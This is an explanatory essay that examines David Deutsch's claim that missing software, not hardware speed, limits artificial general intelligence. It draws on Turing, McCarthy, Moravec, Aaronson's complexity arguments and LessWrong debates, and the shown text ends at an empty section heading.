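# Would faster hardware make an artificial general intelligence different from a human child? The argument that software is the limit

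## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer program with a mind as general as a person's. Many writers expect an AGI to far surpass people, often because electronic circuits switch much faster than nerve cells fire, so a mind running on them could think much faster than a human. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, and other followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reject this reasoning. They hold that the obstacle to AGI is the lack of a program, not a lack of processing speed. In their view, an AGI on very fast hardware would still be a person who starts out ignorant and has to grow up.

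Hardware is the physical machine that computes, and only its speed and memory matter for this argument. Software is the program the machine runs. Deutsch uses "software" more broadly than most programmers would. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (2022), he told Dwarkesh Patel that it includes the skills and ideas a mind has acquired, as well as any mental contents the genes supply at the start. One of his examples was Brett Hall, a populariser of his work, who would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said Hall never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process of learning it, and that nothing about his hardware prevents him.

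A speed-up, in the strict sense, means running the same program k times faster and changing nothing else. If k is 1,000, a computation that took 1,000 minutes takes one minute and gives the same output. A universal computer is one that can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory.

The term AGI has two meanings. Most forecasters mean a system that matches people across most intellectual work, so they judge it by what it can do. Deutsch means a program that can create explanations as people do. A system that did most office work by recombining existing knowledge would meet the forecasters' definition but not Deutsch's. A newly started AGI in his sense might fail every professional examination, for the same reason a three-year-old would. Deutsch and Siskin therefore include in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the record of a talk in Cambridge, the point that progress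 in AI is not progress in AGI, which sounds odd under the forecasters' definition.

Deutsch draws on critical rationalism, Popper's theory that knowledge grows by guessing and criticising the guesses. Popper opposed it to induction, the idea that people extract general truths from repeated observation. On his account, people start with a problem, guess at a solution, and then look for faults in the guess by argument or experiment. A guess that survives stands until somebody finds a fault in it. In *Machine Guessing I*, the philosopher David Miller concludes that all knowledge rests on blind conjecture, because nobody can derive a hypothesis directly from experience. Deutsch applies the theory to all thinking, not just science. For example, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do, and correct the guess when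 it fails.

### The texts

Deutsch has made the argument across several works. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) sets out his general theory of minds. His essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, explains why he thought AGI research had got nowhere. He makes the remark about hardware in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), a chapter in a collection of essays on AI by various authors.

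The bluntest versions come from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk whose members mostly favour a probabilistic theory of knowledge over Popper's. A user called curi was the most persistent Popperian there. On 22 November 2017 curi posted *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion*, which linked to his letter to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of AI. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* seems to date from about the same time, since its commenters treat the game-playing program AlphaZero as recent news. The post, written on behalf of "curi and myself", is offered as a summary of a view that Deutsch shares. *What if you are wrong?*, by another user of the period, Fallibilist, makes the same points in nearly the same words, so one person may have written both posts.

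The person who started the LessWrong thread *Questions about AGI's Importance* asks, as a challenge, "Is there some argument that human thinking problems are primarily due to hardware constraints?" He also asks why AGIs should think better than people and how to educate them. He is probably curi, because he links to an essay of his own on Fallible Ideas, a site that curi founded.

One participant gave the standard case for speed. The brain sends signals at a millionth of the speed of light and its cells fire about a hundred times a second, so an AI should think over 10,000 times faster, a figure the participant called an arbitrary but conservative lower bound. Someone answered that a calculator adds faster than he does, but that doesn't make it smarter. A calculator runs a different program from a mind, though, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the same mind ran faster.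 The argument from nerve signals is also incomplete, because it compares only components. Another participant maintained that the brain as a whole still did more processing each second than any existing computer.

### Five premises

Put together, the pieces make an argument with five premises, where AGI has Deutsch's meaning throughout.

1. Brains and computers are both universal, so their hardware differs only in speed and memory.
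2. What makes a mind general is a program, and nobody has yet written it.
3. Knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, and processor speed does not set the pace.
4. A new AGI would have this program but little knowledge, as a child does.
5. People can use the same faster hardware.

The conclusion is that speed alone makes no difference in kind between an AGI and a human being.

Deutsch states Premise 1 himself, without hedging. He writes in the 2019 essay that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything that AGIs can, within limits of speed and memory. Talking to Patel, he addressed the objection that some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, might need special hardware. If a particular part of the brain produced one of these, he argued, it would still connect to the rest through electrical signals and chemicals,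 so an artificial device could replace it by computing which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. He treats universality as a matter of physics rather than logic. The premise also needs the brain to be a universal machine, not just something that such a machine could simulate. Hall pressed him on this in Naval's podcast *Deutsch Files II*, pointing out that a computer could simulate a tree too, yet nobody calls a tree a computer.

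Premise 1 does not distinguish people from other animals. According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a dog's brain is a universal computer too, and Deutsch told Patel he guessed that somebody could in principle transfer a human mind's program into an ape's brain, though he said doing it would be highly immoral. So nearly everything distinctive about people must be in the program, which is premise 2.

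Deutsch calls a being with the right program a universal explainer, meaning that it can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he says that the person is the running program, not the computer. He also calls the whole problem of building an AGI a matter of philosophy rather than computer science or neurophysiology. He thought that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. Yet he also thought that a single idea might be all that was missing, because humans are universal explainers and apes are not, so the information for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

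Deutsch is more cautious about whether generality comes in degrees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong post, reproduces the passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he introduces as "my guess" the view that every AI, by which he meant what he later called AGI, is a person. He grants that levels between an AI and a universal explainer are conceivable, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* says without this caution that a thing can create either any knowledge that it is possible to create or none. Its reason is that universality is easy to achieve. Washing machines contain general-purpose chips because a chip that could do only part of what a computer does would be harder to make. That is a fair point about chips, but whether it applies to minds depends on how the unknown program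 works, and critical rationalists say themselves that they can't yet formalise "idea", "explanation" or "criticism".

Premise 3 has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the speed at which knowledge grows depends on much besides hardware. Deutsch's evidence from prehistory is that human ancestors had brains capable of explanatory thought for hundreds of thousands of years, yet almost nothing improved. He blames culture, arguing that adults trained children so thoroughly to fear anything new that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. If he has the history right, capable hardware can exist for a very long time and produce almost no progress. He also argues that a larger population helps progress but has never yet been the biggest factor, and he cites ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world.

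The LessWrong post goes much further, claiming that there is "no direct connection between speed of knowledge creation and underlying hardware speed". Its author gives two reasons. First, people do not use their brains' computational resources to the maximum, so those resources cannot be the bottleneck. Second, how fast somebody learns depends on what else they know, including ideas that block other ideas. By these he means what Deutsch calls static memes, which persist by disabling criticism of themselves.

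Deutsch does not make this argument in his 2019 essay or in his conversation with Patel. The closest he comes is telling Patel that people do not use their full memory. He answers the worry about hardware by saying that faster machines pose no special danger because they will speed up human thought too. This assumes that faster machines speed up thought, which conflicts with the argument that software is the limit.

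The strong form also fits badly with premise 1. If thinking is computation, then guessing and criticising are steps in a computation, and a machine that runs k times faster gets through the same steps in 1/k of the time. A defender can rightly answer that a faster mind stuck on a bad idea would still be stuck, but a mind that was making progress would make it sooner. One reader of the post proposed a test in which two players enter the same chess program in a tournament, one on the hardware that ran AlphaZero and the other on a 486, a processor from around 1990. The program on the AlphaZero hardware would clearly win. The author can reply that game-playing programs don't create knowledge, but he then has no example in which extra speed fails to help a process that is already working. The same reader also asked why evolution would build a brain that uses so much energy and then leave much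 of it idle even when lives depended on it.

Premise 4 rests on a comparison that Deutsch makes for a narrower purpose. He writes that creating an AGI is "much more akin to raising a child" than to other programming, because it involves morality, culture and free will, and because no fixed test specifies what the program's output ought to be. In the 2012 essay he adds that to "program" an AGI that is already running would be to educate it. Neither passage says outright that an AGI begins with little knowledge. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* supplies that step by arguing that nobody can upload knowledge into a mind. A teacher can only present an idea and persuade the AI to re-create it through its own guesses and criticisms, so AIs will need parenting. The reader with the chess test objected that the author pictured every possible AI as a baby without giving any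 grounds. Popper's theory of learning provides some grounds, but somebody who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the premise.

Deutsch argues for premise 5 in the 2019 essay, where he uses the word "fallacy" for the fear that steadily improving hardware makes AGIs a special danger. He replies that people will have the same technology, and that they have thought with the help of tools since they invented writing and tallying. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use that computer to think just as fast. Patel immediately objected to the idea that anyone can arbitrarily and easily expand a brain's speed and memory. His doubt is about engineering, whereas the other four premises are about minds and knowledge. Without premise 5, the conclusion about kinds could still hold, but there would be no assurance that an AGI could not keep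 a large and lasting lead.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Software is the limit" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

- The arrival claim: software limits when AGI arrives.
- The range claim: speed adds no new kinds of thought.
- The upbringing claim: a fast AGI still has to grow up.

The arrival claim is about research. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a convert to Deutsch's view, restates it for the age of large language models, arguing that AGI in the strong sense is "a software design problem" and will not emerge from scaling. AI Impacts takes the opposite view in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), which lists the earlier arrival of any given AI capability among the possible effects of dramatically better hardware. The range claim is about what a mind could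 ever understand, and it rests on premises 1 and 2. The upbringing claim is about the early life of one particular mind, and it needs premise 4.

Any one of the three claims could be true without the others. Suppose a lack of programming insight is holding AGI back, but the program, once found, can understand things no human could, and engineers can supply it with ready-made knowledge. Then only the arrival claim is true.

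Suppose researchers create an AGI by simulating evolution on enormous computers, a route Deutsch considers but condemns because of the suffering it would cause. Hardware would then have determined when AGI arrived. The AGI might still have exactly the range of a human mind. Its makers might also produce more AGIs by copying a mature one, since, as Deutsch notes, an AGI program can be copied at the touch of a button. The copies would then have no childhood of their own. In that case, only the claim about range would hold.

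We can just as easily imagine an AGI that arises through sheer computing power, has thoughts no human could have, and still has to learn everything from the beginning, so only the claim about upbringing remains.

None of Deutsch's three premises is about how long anything takes. His conclusion is compatible with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, a mind that does all a human mind can do, but much faster. It would be a person, with a person's range, who did a thousand years of thinking in one year. Deutsch also accepts that differences of degree can be large. He wrote in 2012 that a single exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm if they turn to evil. He regards that danger as an old problem that has nothing to do with AGI. Somebody could accept all his premises about minds and still think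 that speed makes the old problem much worse.

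## Does universality leave speed and memory as the only differences?

Premise 1 goes back to a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. He described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move left and go to state B. Each table defines a different machine, and Turing showed that one of these machines can compute anything that any of the others can.

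A universal machine imitates another machine, M, by treating M's table of rules as data. Somebody copies the table onto the universal machine's tape, along with M's input and a note of M's starting state. The universal machine then repeatedly finds the symbol where M's head would be, looks up the rule for that symbol and M's current state, carries out the rule on the copied input, and updates the note. It stops when M would stop, with M's answer on its tape.

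If the universal machine takes 50 steps to simulate each step of M, and both machines run at the same rate, a job that takes M a minute takes the universal machine 50 minutes. The multiplier depends on how alike the two machines are. It sometimes grows with the length of the job, because a single-tape machine has to move its head back and forth between places that M could reach directly. Between ordinary computers, though, the growth is at most polynomial, so the number of steps is no more than a fixed power of the original. The simulation also needs enough memory for M's table and everything M would store. Slowness only delays the answer, but a machine that runs out of memory can't finish the job unless somebody adds more tape.

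No physical machine has an endless tape. In a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch said that the computer he was speaking on differs from a universal Turing machine only because it has finite memory and will eventually break down, and that their call wasn't running into either limit. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* thinks this undermines the argument, since no finite machine makes the jump to infinity that true universality needs. Another commenter answered that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Computer scientists use the word "universal" in roughly this sense too, and it seems good enough for comparing a brain with a computer, provided that somebody can supply the memory.

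Deutsch told Walker that an ordinary universal machine can compute the same classical functions as a quantum computer, which exploits interference between quantum states. But the known general methods for simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one take exponentially more steps as the problem grows. So two universal machines can differ in speed by far more than a fixed factor k.

### Deutsch's case about hardware

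Deutsch told Patel that brains can run any program, but immediately qualified the word "any". Two people who will both be dead in a hundred years can have only so many conversations. Nobody could solve every travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because some would take longer than the age of the universe. Nor could a computer simulate the whole universe. He regards these as shortages of time and memory, which he distinguishes from limits on what a machine can compute at all. He argued that people can overcome these shortages with whatever technology other minds use to overcome them.

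For hardware that is special in some other way, he relied on his argument that a computing device could replace any part of the brain. For example, someone born without the part that produces love could feel love once they had the device.

This is a good argument, but it works only if the replacement for each piece of brain answers about as quickly as the original. If a piece of brain answers within a hundredth of a second, a simulation that takes a week to reach the same result can't replace it. So Deutsch's argument that special hardware reduces to computation itself depends on speed. Engineers may be able to build fast enough replacements for every part of the brain, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

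Pinker raised a practical version of this worry when he said that a washing machine's chip may be universal but would be a poor choice for playing video games. Deutsch agreed that universality doesn't extend to input and output, and that designers may always want custom chips for graphics, though he recalled programming his first video game on a Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. Pinker also doubted that a brain rebuilt in silicon would feel anything. Deutsch replied that if experience could vanish while the computation carried on, the mind would have to contain something besides computation, which he called dualism. Pinker's doubt doesn't contradict the range claim if "range" means what a mind can work out and explain, because he didn't deny that a computer could simulate the brain's processing.

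Deutsch also told Walker that universality means some program must be an AGI, and that no program could be more than an AGI, because none can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. Pinker answered that this holds only with arbitrary time and computing power. Deutsch thought the universal machine mainly lacked knowledge. It can run a program for speaking any language, but it comes with almost no knowledge, so somebody has to create the knowledge that goes into the program.

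### From running any program to understanding anything

It is a theorem that an idealised universal machine can run any program, but it is a conjecture that people can understand anything. The conjecture doesn't follow from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that any step-by-step procedure can. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admiring essay, claims that it does, saying that the universality of people "falls out of" the thesis. But Deutsch's followers themselves say that a dog's brain is a universal computer and that a dog explains nothing. Somebody has to supply the program that a computer runs, whereas a universal explainer has to come up with new explanations for itself.

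Some of Deutsch's defenders recognize that a universal computer is not necessarily a universal explainer. alanf, who argued Deutsch's side on LessWrong, pointed out that Deutsch discusses possible levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer. Deutsch would have had little reason to do so if being a universal computer were enough.

Deutsch argues for the further step in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means we lack speed and memory, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. He quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. If Rees means that no amount of automation would help, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable,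 which he considers as arbitrary as an appeal to the supernatural.

The weak point is the second half of the dilemma. Rees could believe that everything has an explanation but that some explanations are available only to minds unlike ours. Deutsch answers that a realm explicable only to superhumans is no better than the myth of Persephone, because anybody could invoke such a realm to protect any belief. When Patel pressed him on whether some problems might be insoluble, he granted that no experiment could refute his view, and argued instead that someone who says a thing is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians who call a proposition undecidable can do this, but people who say that a human mind could never understand consciousness have so far given no comparable explanation.

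That seems right as a rule for debate, and it is a good reason not to believe in any limit that somebody proposes without an argument, but it isn't evidence that there are no limits. One LessWrong commenter observed that if some idea is beyond humans, no human can think of it, and we could only ever notice our own confusion. Deutsch offers the same kind of support in chapter 7, where he writes that explaining and related attributes, such as consciousness, all seem to have arrived in humans in one jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument for separating them. This is consistent with his cautious description of the view as a guess.

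Another reader of the LessWrong post objected to this step with an example from his childhood. In kindergarten he knew some arithmetic and could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" from which computers are built. So he could have performed any basic operation of a computer. But he could not have understood how group theory, a branch of mathematics, bears on the physics of semiconductors. If he had worked through the operations, he wouldn't have known why he was doing them or how they related to anything else. If he had forgotten a piece, he couldn't have derived it again and might not have noticed that it was missing.

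The example shows that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. It is weaker as an argument against Deutsch, because the child grew up and came to understand the physics. By his own account, he could probably have followed it early in high school with some extra effort. His brain matured in the meantime, so hardware may have played a part, but he had also learned a great deal, and Deutsch would attribute the change to that learning. To refute the conjecture, a critic would need an idea that a person could never understand, however much they learned and whatever tools they had. Nobody in the thread produced one, and it is hard to see how anybody could.

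### What is possible in principle and what is possible in practice

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) objects to relying so much on whether a problem is computable at all. Almost every problem that people want to solve is computable, so the important difference is how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the growth is polynomial, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if it is exponential, such as 2ⁿ. Ordinary computers can multiply two long numbers efficiently, but there is no known efficient method for them to split a long number into its prime factors.

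Aaronson takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956. In principle, a computer can find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by trying every string of that length and checking whether any is a valid proof. But even with a two-symbol alphabet there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer has checked them all. Differences of this size are formally differences of degree, but Aaronson says we have to treat them as differences of kind. He compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

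This matters for Deutsch's remark that an AGI program must exist. Aaronson imagines a giant table that lists every possible conversation up to some enormous length, together with what a given person would say next. The table is finite, so a program that passes for a human in conversation certainly exists, but the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Proving that a program exists therefore doesn't show that anyone could build it. The human brain gives Deutsch a better reason to expect a program of manageable size, since it already does the job inside a skull. Even then, the mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson, an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. Evolution did find brains, though it had about four billion years. If Kalai's possibility were real, we would lack the software because we lacked the computing power to find it.

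Aaronson also includes time in what it means to know something. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same fact. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge seems to mean having a method that answers questions in a reasonable time. If understanding works the same way, then speed is part of understanding, and "the same range apart from speed" is a weaker claim than it appears.

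Like Deutsch, he nevertheless rejects the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. In a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he argues that beyond a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, so we could still follow a much faster mind by playing its history in "extreme slow motion". His example is a human who thinks 10,000 times faster than the rest of us. At that ratio, a person who spent 80 years doing nothing else could replay any 70 hours or so of the fast mind's thought, but not a whole year.

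### What a million-fold speed-up buys

How much a faster machine can do depends on the method it uses. A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes about 10¹² steps in 17 minutes, and one a million times faster completes about 10¹⁸ in the same time.

| Method | Steps for an input of size n | Largest n before | Largest n after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over n bits | 2ⁿ | about 40 | about 60 |
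| Cubic-time method | n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Linear-time method | n | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

Exhaustive search tries every combination of binary digits, so each extra digit doubles the work. A machine k times faster can therefore handle only log₂ k more digits in the same time, which is just under 20 when k is a million. If the work instead grows as the cube of the input size, the same speedup allows an input 100 times larger, and if it grows linearly, a million times larger.

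Extra speed is still useful for exhaustive search. The 60-digit search in the table would take the original machine about 32 years and the faster one 17 minutes, which could matter a lot to somebody who needs the answer. But the extra speed barely increases the size of problem that exhaustive search can solve. Gödel's search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings would still be hopeless, because the faster machine would need as long as the original machine needs for about 2⁹⁸⁰. A cubic-time method, if there were one, would handle the same 1,000 symbols in a billion steps, which would take the original machine one second.

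Aaronson gives an example where people can see the better method at once. You can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. A person only has to count the pigeons and the holes to know this. But when the problem is written as a formula in logic, standard solving programs try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, because they don't find the overall reason why no arrangement can work. This is probably the best illustration of Deutsch's view that the program matters more than the processor.

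With a good method, however, speed can be decisive, and there is reason to think that human thought is closer to this case. Conjecture can't be a blind search through every possible theory, even though Popperians describe it as blind, because then nobody would have found a complex theory. Aaronson makes a similar point about evolution. The number of tornadoes needed to assemble an aeroplane from a junkyard grows exponentially with the number of parts, but simulated evolution often finds interesting solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, because selection keeps partial successes and builds on them. Guessing and criticising should gain in the same way whenever criticism removes many bad ideas at once and a surviving idea makes the next guess better. If so, a mind that is already making progress would gain a lot from running faster. We can't tell from the table how much,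 because we don't know how the difficulty of finding an explanation grows, and it may well vary by subject.

The limits that complexity theory establishes are also a weaker argument against a fast AGI than they seem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the alarming results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Deutsch used the travelling salesman problem to illustrate the limits of speed, yet people have found the optimal route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible, which is close enough for a delivery firm. The essay also quotes Aaronson's observation that hard problems are hard for brains as well as computers, so a machine would only need better imperfect shortcuts than ours to outdo us. Better shortcuts are better software, but a machine with equally good shortcuts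 and far more speed would also outdo us.

So the objection from complexity somewhat weakens both sides. Speed alone would not let an AGI overcome exponential growth in the computation a problem requires, and its makers could not rely on speed to make up for a poor program. But Deutsch's phrase "apart from speed and memory capacity" covers differences large enough to determine which problems a mind ever solves.

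### Is memory a separate case?

A person who runs out of room in their head can write things down, but that might not help with a thought that has to be held in mind all at once. If the thought is too big for working memory, the small store people use to keep things in mind while thinking, they could read its pieces one after another and never grasp the whole.

In the theory of computation, no computation has to be held all at once. A Turing machine's head reads one square at a time and its control stores only its current state, yet with enough tape the machine can carry out any computation. The objection therefore has to rest on the earlier distinction between running a program and understanding it. If a person works through a long calculation with a notebook, the reader who gave the kindergarten example would say that the understanding lies in the person and the notebook together, unless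 the important points end up back in the person's head. He thinks they did in Einstein's case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* extends this idea to an ant with billions of years and whole galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and somebody would first have to explain how the ant knew what to do with them. Deutsch could fairly reply that an ant, unlike a person, lacks the right program.

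Deutsch answers that memory, like speed, can be added. He also doubts that we are short of it. In the conversation with Patel, he noted that he wasn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano and drive a car while he talked. But that example concerns long-term storage and doesn't show that working memory has room to spare.

A stronger reply would be that explanations reduce how much a mind has to hold. For example, someone who notices that there are more pigeons than holes can conclude that at least two pigeons must share a hole, without considering any particular arrangement. Much of mathematics and science similarly replaces a vast number of cases with one idea that a person can keep in mind. But it would be very lucky if every truth had an explanation short enough for human working memory, and universality gives no reason to expect this.

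That leaves adding memory to the brain itself. Even the reader with the kindergarten example accepted that if someone slowly extended his brain with seamlessly integrated hardware, his future self could come to understand anything. He only denied that this future self could explain it all to his present self. Whether anybody can build such an extension is an engineering question. Without one, a mind with a much larger working memory might have ideas that an unaided person could check line by line but never grasp as a whole.

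## Has progress towards AGI been limited by software or by computing power?

The claim that AGI is limited by software rather than hardware is almost as old as the electronic computer. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) considered what a computer would need to do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He called the problem "mainly one of programming". He thought engineers would also have to improve their machines, but he expected them to succeed.

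In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of this capacity, and that most of the rest probably holds visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. That is about half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. Engineers could already build a memory of 10⁷ bits.

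He thought that machines were probably fast enough already, because their counterparts to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. This is the weakest step in his argument because it compares only components, as does the later argument from nerve signals. A brain's cells all work at the same time, while a computer of 1950 carried out roughly one operation after another.

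To Turing, the programming seemed harder than the hardware. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they never threw anything away. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

Turing expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more than 10⁹ bits of storage, but no machine could think as a person does. If Turing's estimate of the hardware needed was right, the missing part must have been the program. But we would see the same outcome if his estimate was much too low.

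John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued that software was the limit. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them", though he acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. His evidence was that programs had some abilities that children usually develop only as teenagers, yet lacked others that two-year-olds have. He thought this was because programs had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to write down.

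Deutsch's 2012 essay also argues that software is the limit, and it goes further than McCarthy did. McCarthy thought that researchers understood only some of the mechanisms of intelligence, whereas Deutsch wrote, in the version from the Oxford Martin School, that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He blamed a "log jam of misconceptions", above all the idea that a mind is a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas. He compared working on that basis to treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. A reader in the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that researchers had made important advances, such as Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Deutsch could consistently answer that these were advances in AI and not in AGI, but then almost no achievement of ordinary AI research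 could count against him.

### The case for hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, came to the opposite view. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer perceive depth by comparing two images. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for this in real time, so the work of a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. Meanwhile, McCarthy was telling people, half in jest, that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins.

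Moravec's experience suggests another explanation for the pattern McCarthy noticed. A two-year-old can recognise a cup and pick it up, which may take an enormous amount of unconscious computation, whereas algebra may take very little. If so, programs would acquire the teenager's abilities first simply because those abilities need less computation.

To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec first compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits. He later used the retina, because researchers knew what it does and had written programs that did something similar. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does took about 10⁹ operations a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, multiplied this by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina, and got 10¹⁴ operations a second. His estimates and dates changed as follows.

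| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in brains and circuits | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

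The estimate rose a hundredfold in roughly twenty-five years. Moravec had found that the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade, so at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by ten years.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that no program could do the brain's job with much less computing. McCarthy rejected the second assumption. He thought that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

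If Moravec's figure is roughly right, though, McCarthy's claim about old computers fails in practice. The machines available to AI researchers in the 1970s performed about 10⁶ operations a second, a hundred-millionth of Moravec's 10¹⁴. Even with the right program and enough memory, one of them would have needed more than three years to compute one second of human thought. It would have been running a mind, but nobody could have talked to it, and its programmers could hardly have debugged it by running it.

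Moravec's history also weakens the argument that decades of failure mean an idea is missing. The computers that AI researchers used stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990, although they became much cheaper. By the mid-1990s expensive workstations were a hundred times faster, and robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, proposed as a general rule that AI performance improves as fast as researchers' machines do. The timing fits, but people were also writing better programs in those years, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

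The years after 2000 fit Moravec's view less well. By then, several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second, his 1980s estimate for a whole brain. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that level with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, but no AGI followed. Moravec pointed out that robotics researchers couldn't use these machines. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also implies that the existence of the hardware isn't enough, because someone has to spend years using it to work out what to run.

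### How big is the missing piece?

Deutsch inferred from the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA that a single idea might be missing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread found a gap in this argument. Suppose that general intelligence needs four ingredients, and that chimpanzees have three of them and humans have all four. The small DNA difference then limits only how much evolution had to add to an ape to supply the fourth. A programmer starts with a computer that has none of the ingredients and has to supply them all.

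Another weakness of the comparison is that a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. A small genetic change could have made the body grow more of the same kind of brain, in which case part of the difference would be hardware. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview that shares its title with his book, Deutsch said that creativity evolved because it let our ancestors take in far more of one another's culture, and he mentioned that larger memory capacity evolved along with it. On this account, the program came first and some of the brain's growth followed because the program made a larger memory useful, but nobody knows whether it happened in that order.

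Turing's analogy between minds and atomic piles is compatible with either view. A neutron fired into a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole theory. The large pile behaves differently because it has more of the same material. Turing didn't claim that this was true of minds, and he said the analogy was not a convincing argument.

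The LessWrong thread also contains a long disagreement about whether computing power could supply the creativity that Deutsch thinks is missing. Deutsch had asked how anybody could specify a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects galaxies. If the specification lists the acceptable explanations, the programmers have already done the creative work. One commenter saw no difficulty, writing that "creativity is just search". A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and check them against the data. He admitted that this would be inefficient but considered that an engineering problem.

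Another commenter replied that this was correct but no more helpful than saying that dark matter is just physics. A third compared it to defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. Both replies are fair, since a blind search through hypotheses is as hopeless as Gödel's search through proofs. It is more plausible that creativity is a search guided by experience. One participant, who shared Deutsch's belief that AGI was distant, thought that a good procedure would probably still look at vast numbers of explanations and discard most of them very early. If he is right, software and computing power can partly replace each other, because better guidance reduces the number of explanations a program has to examine and faster hardware lets it examine more of them.

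### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

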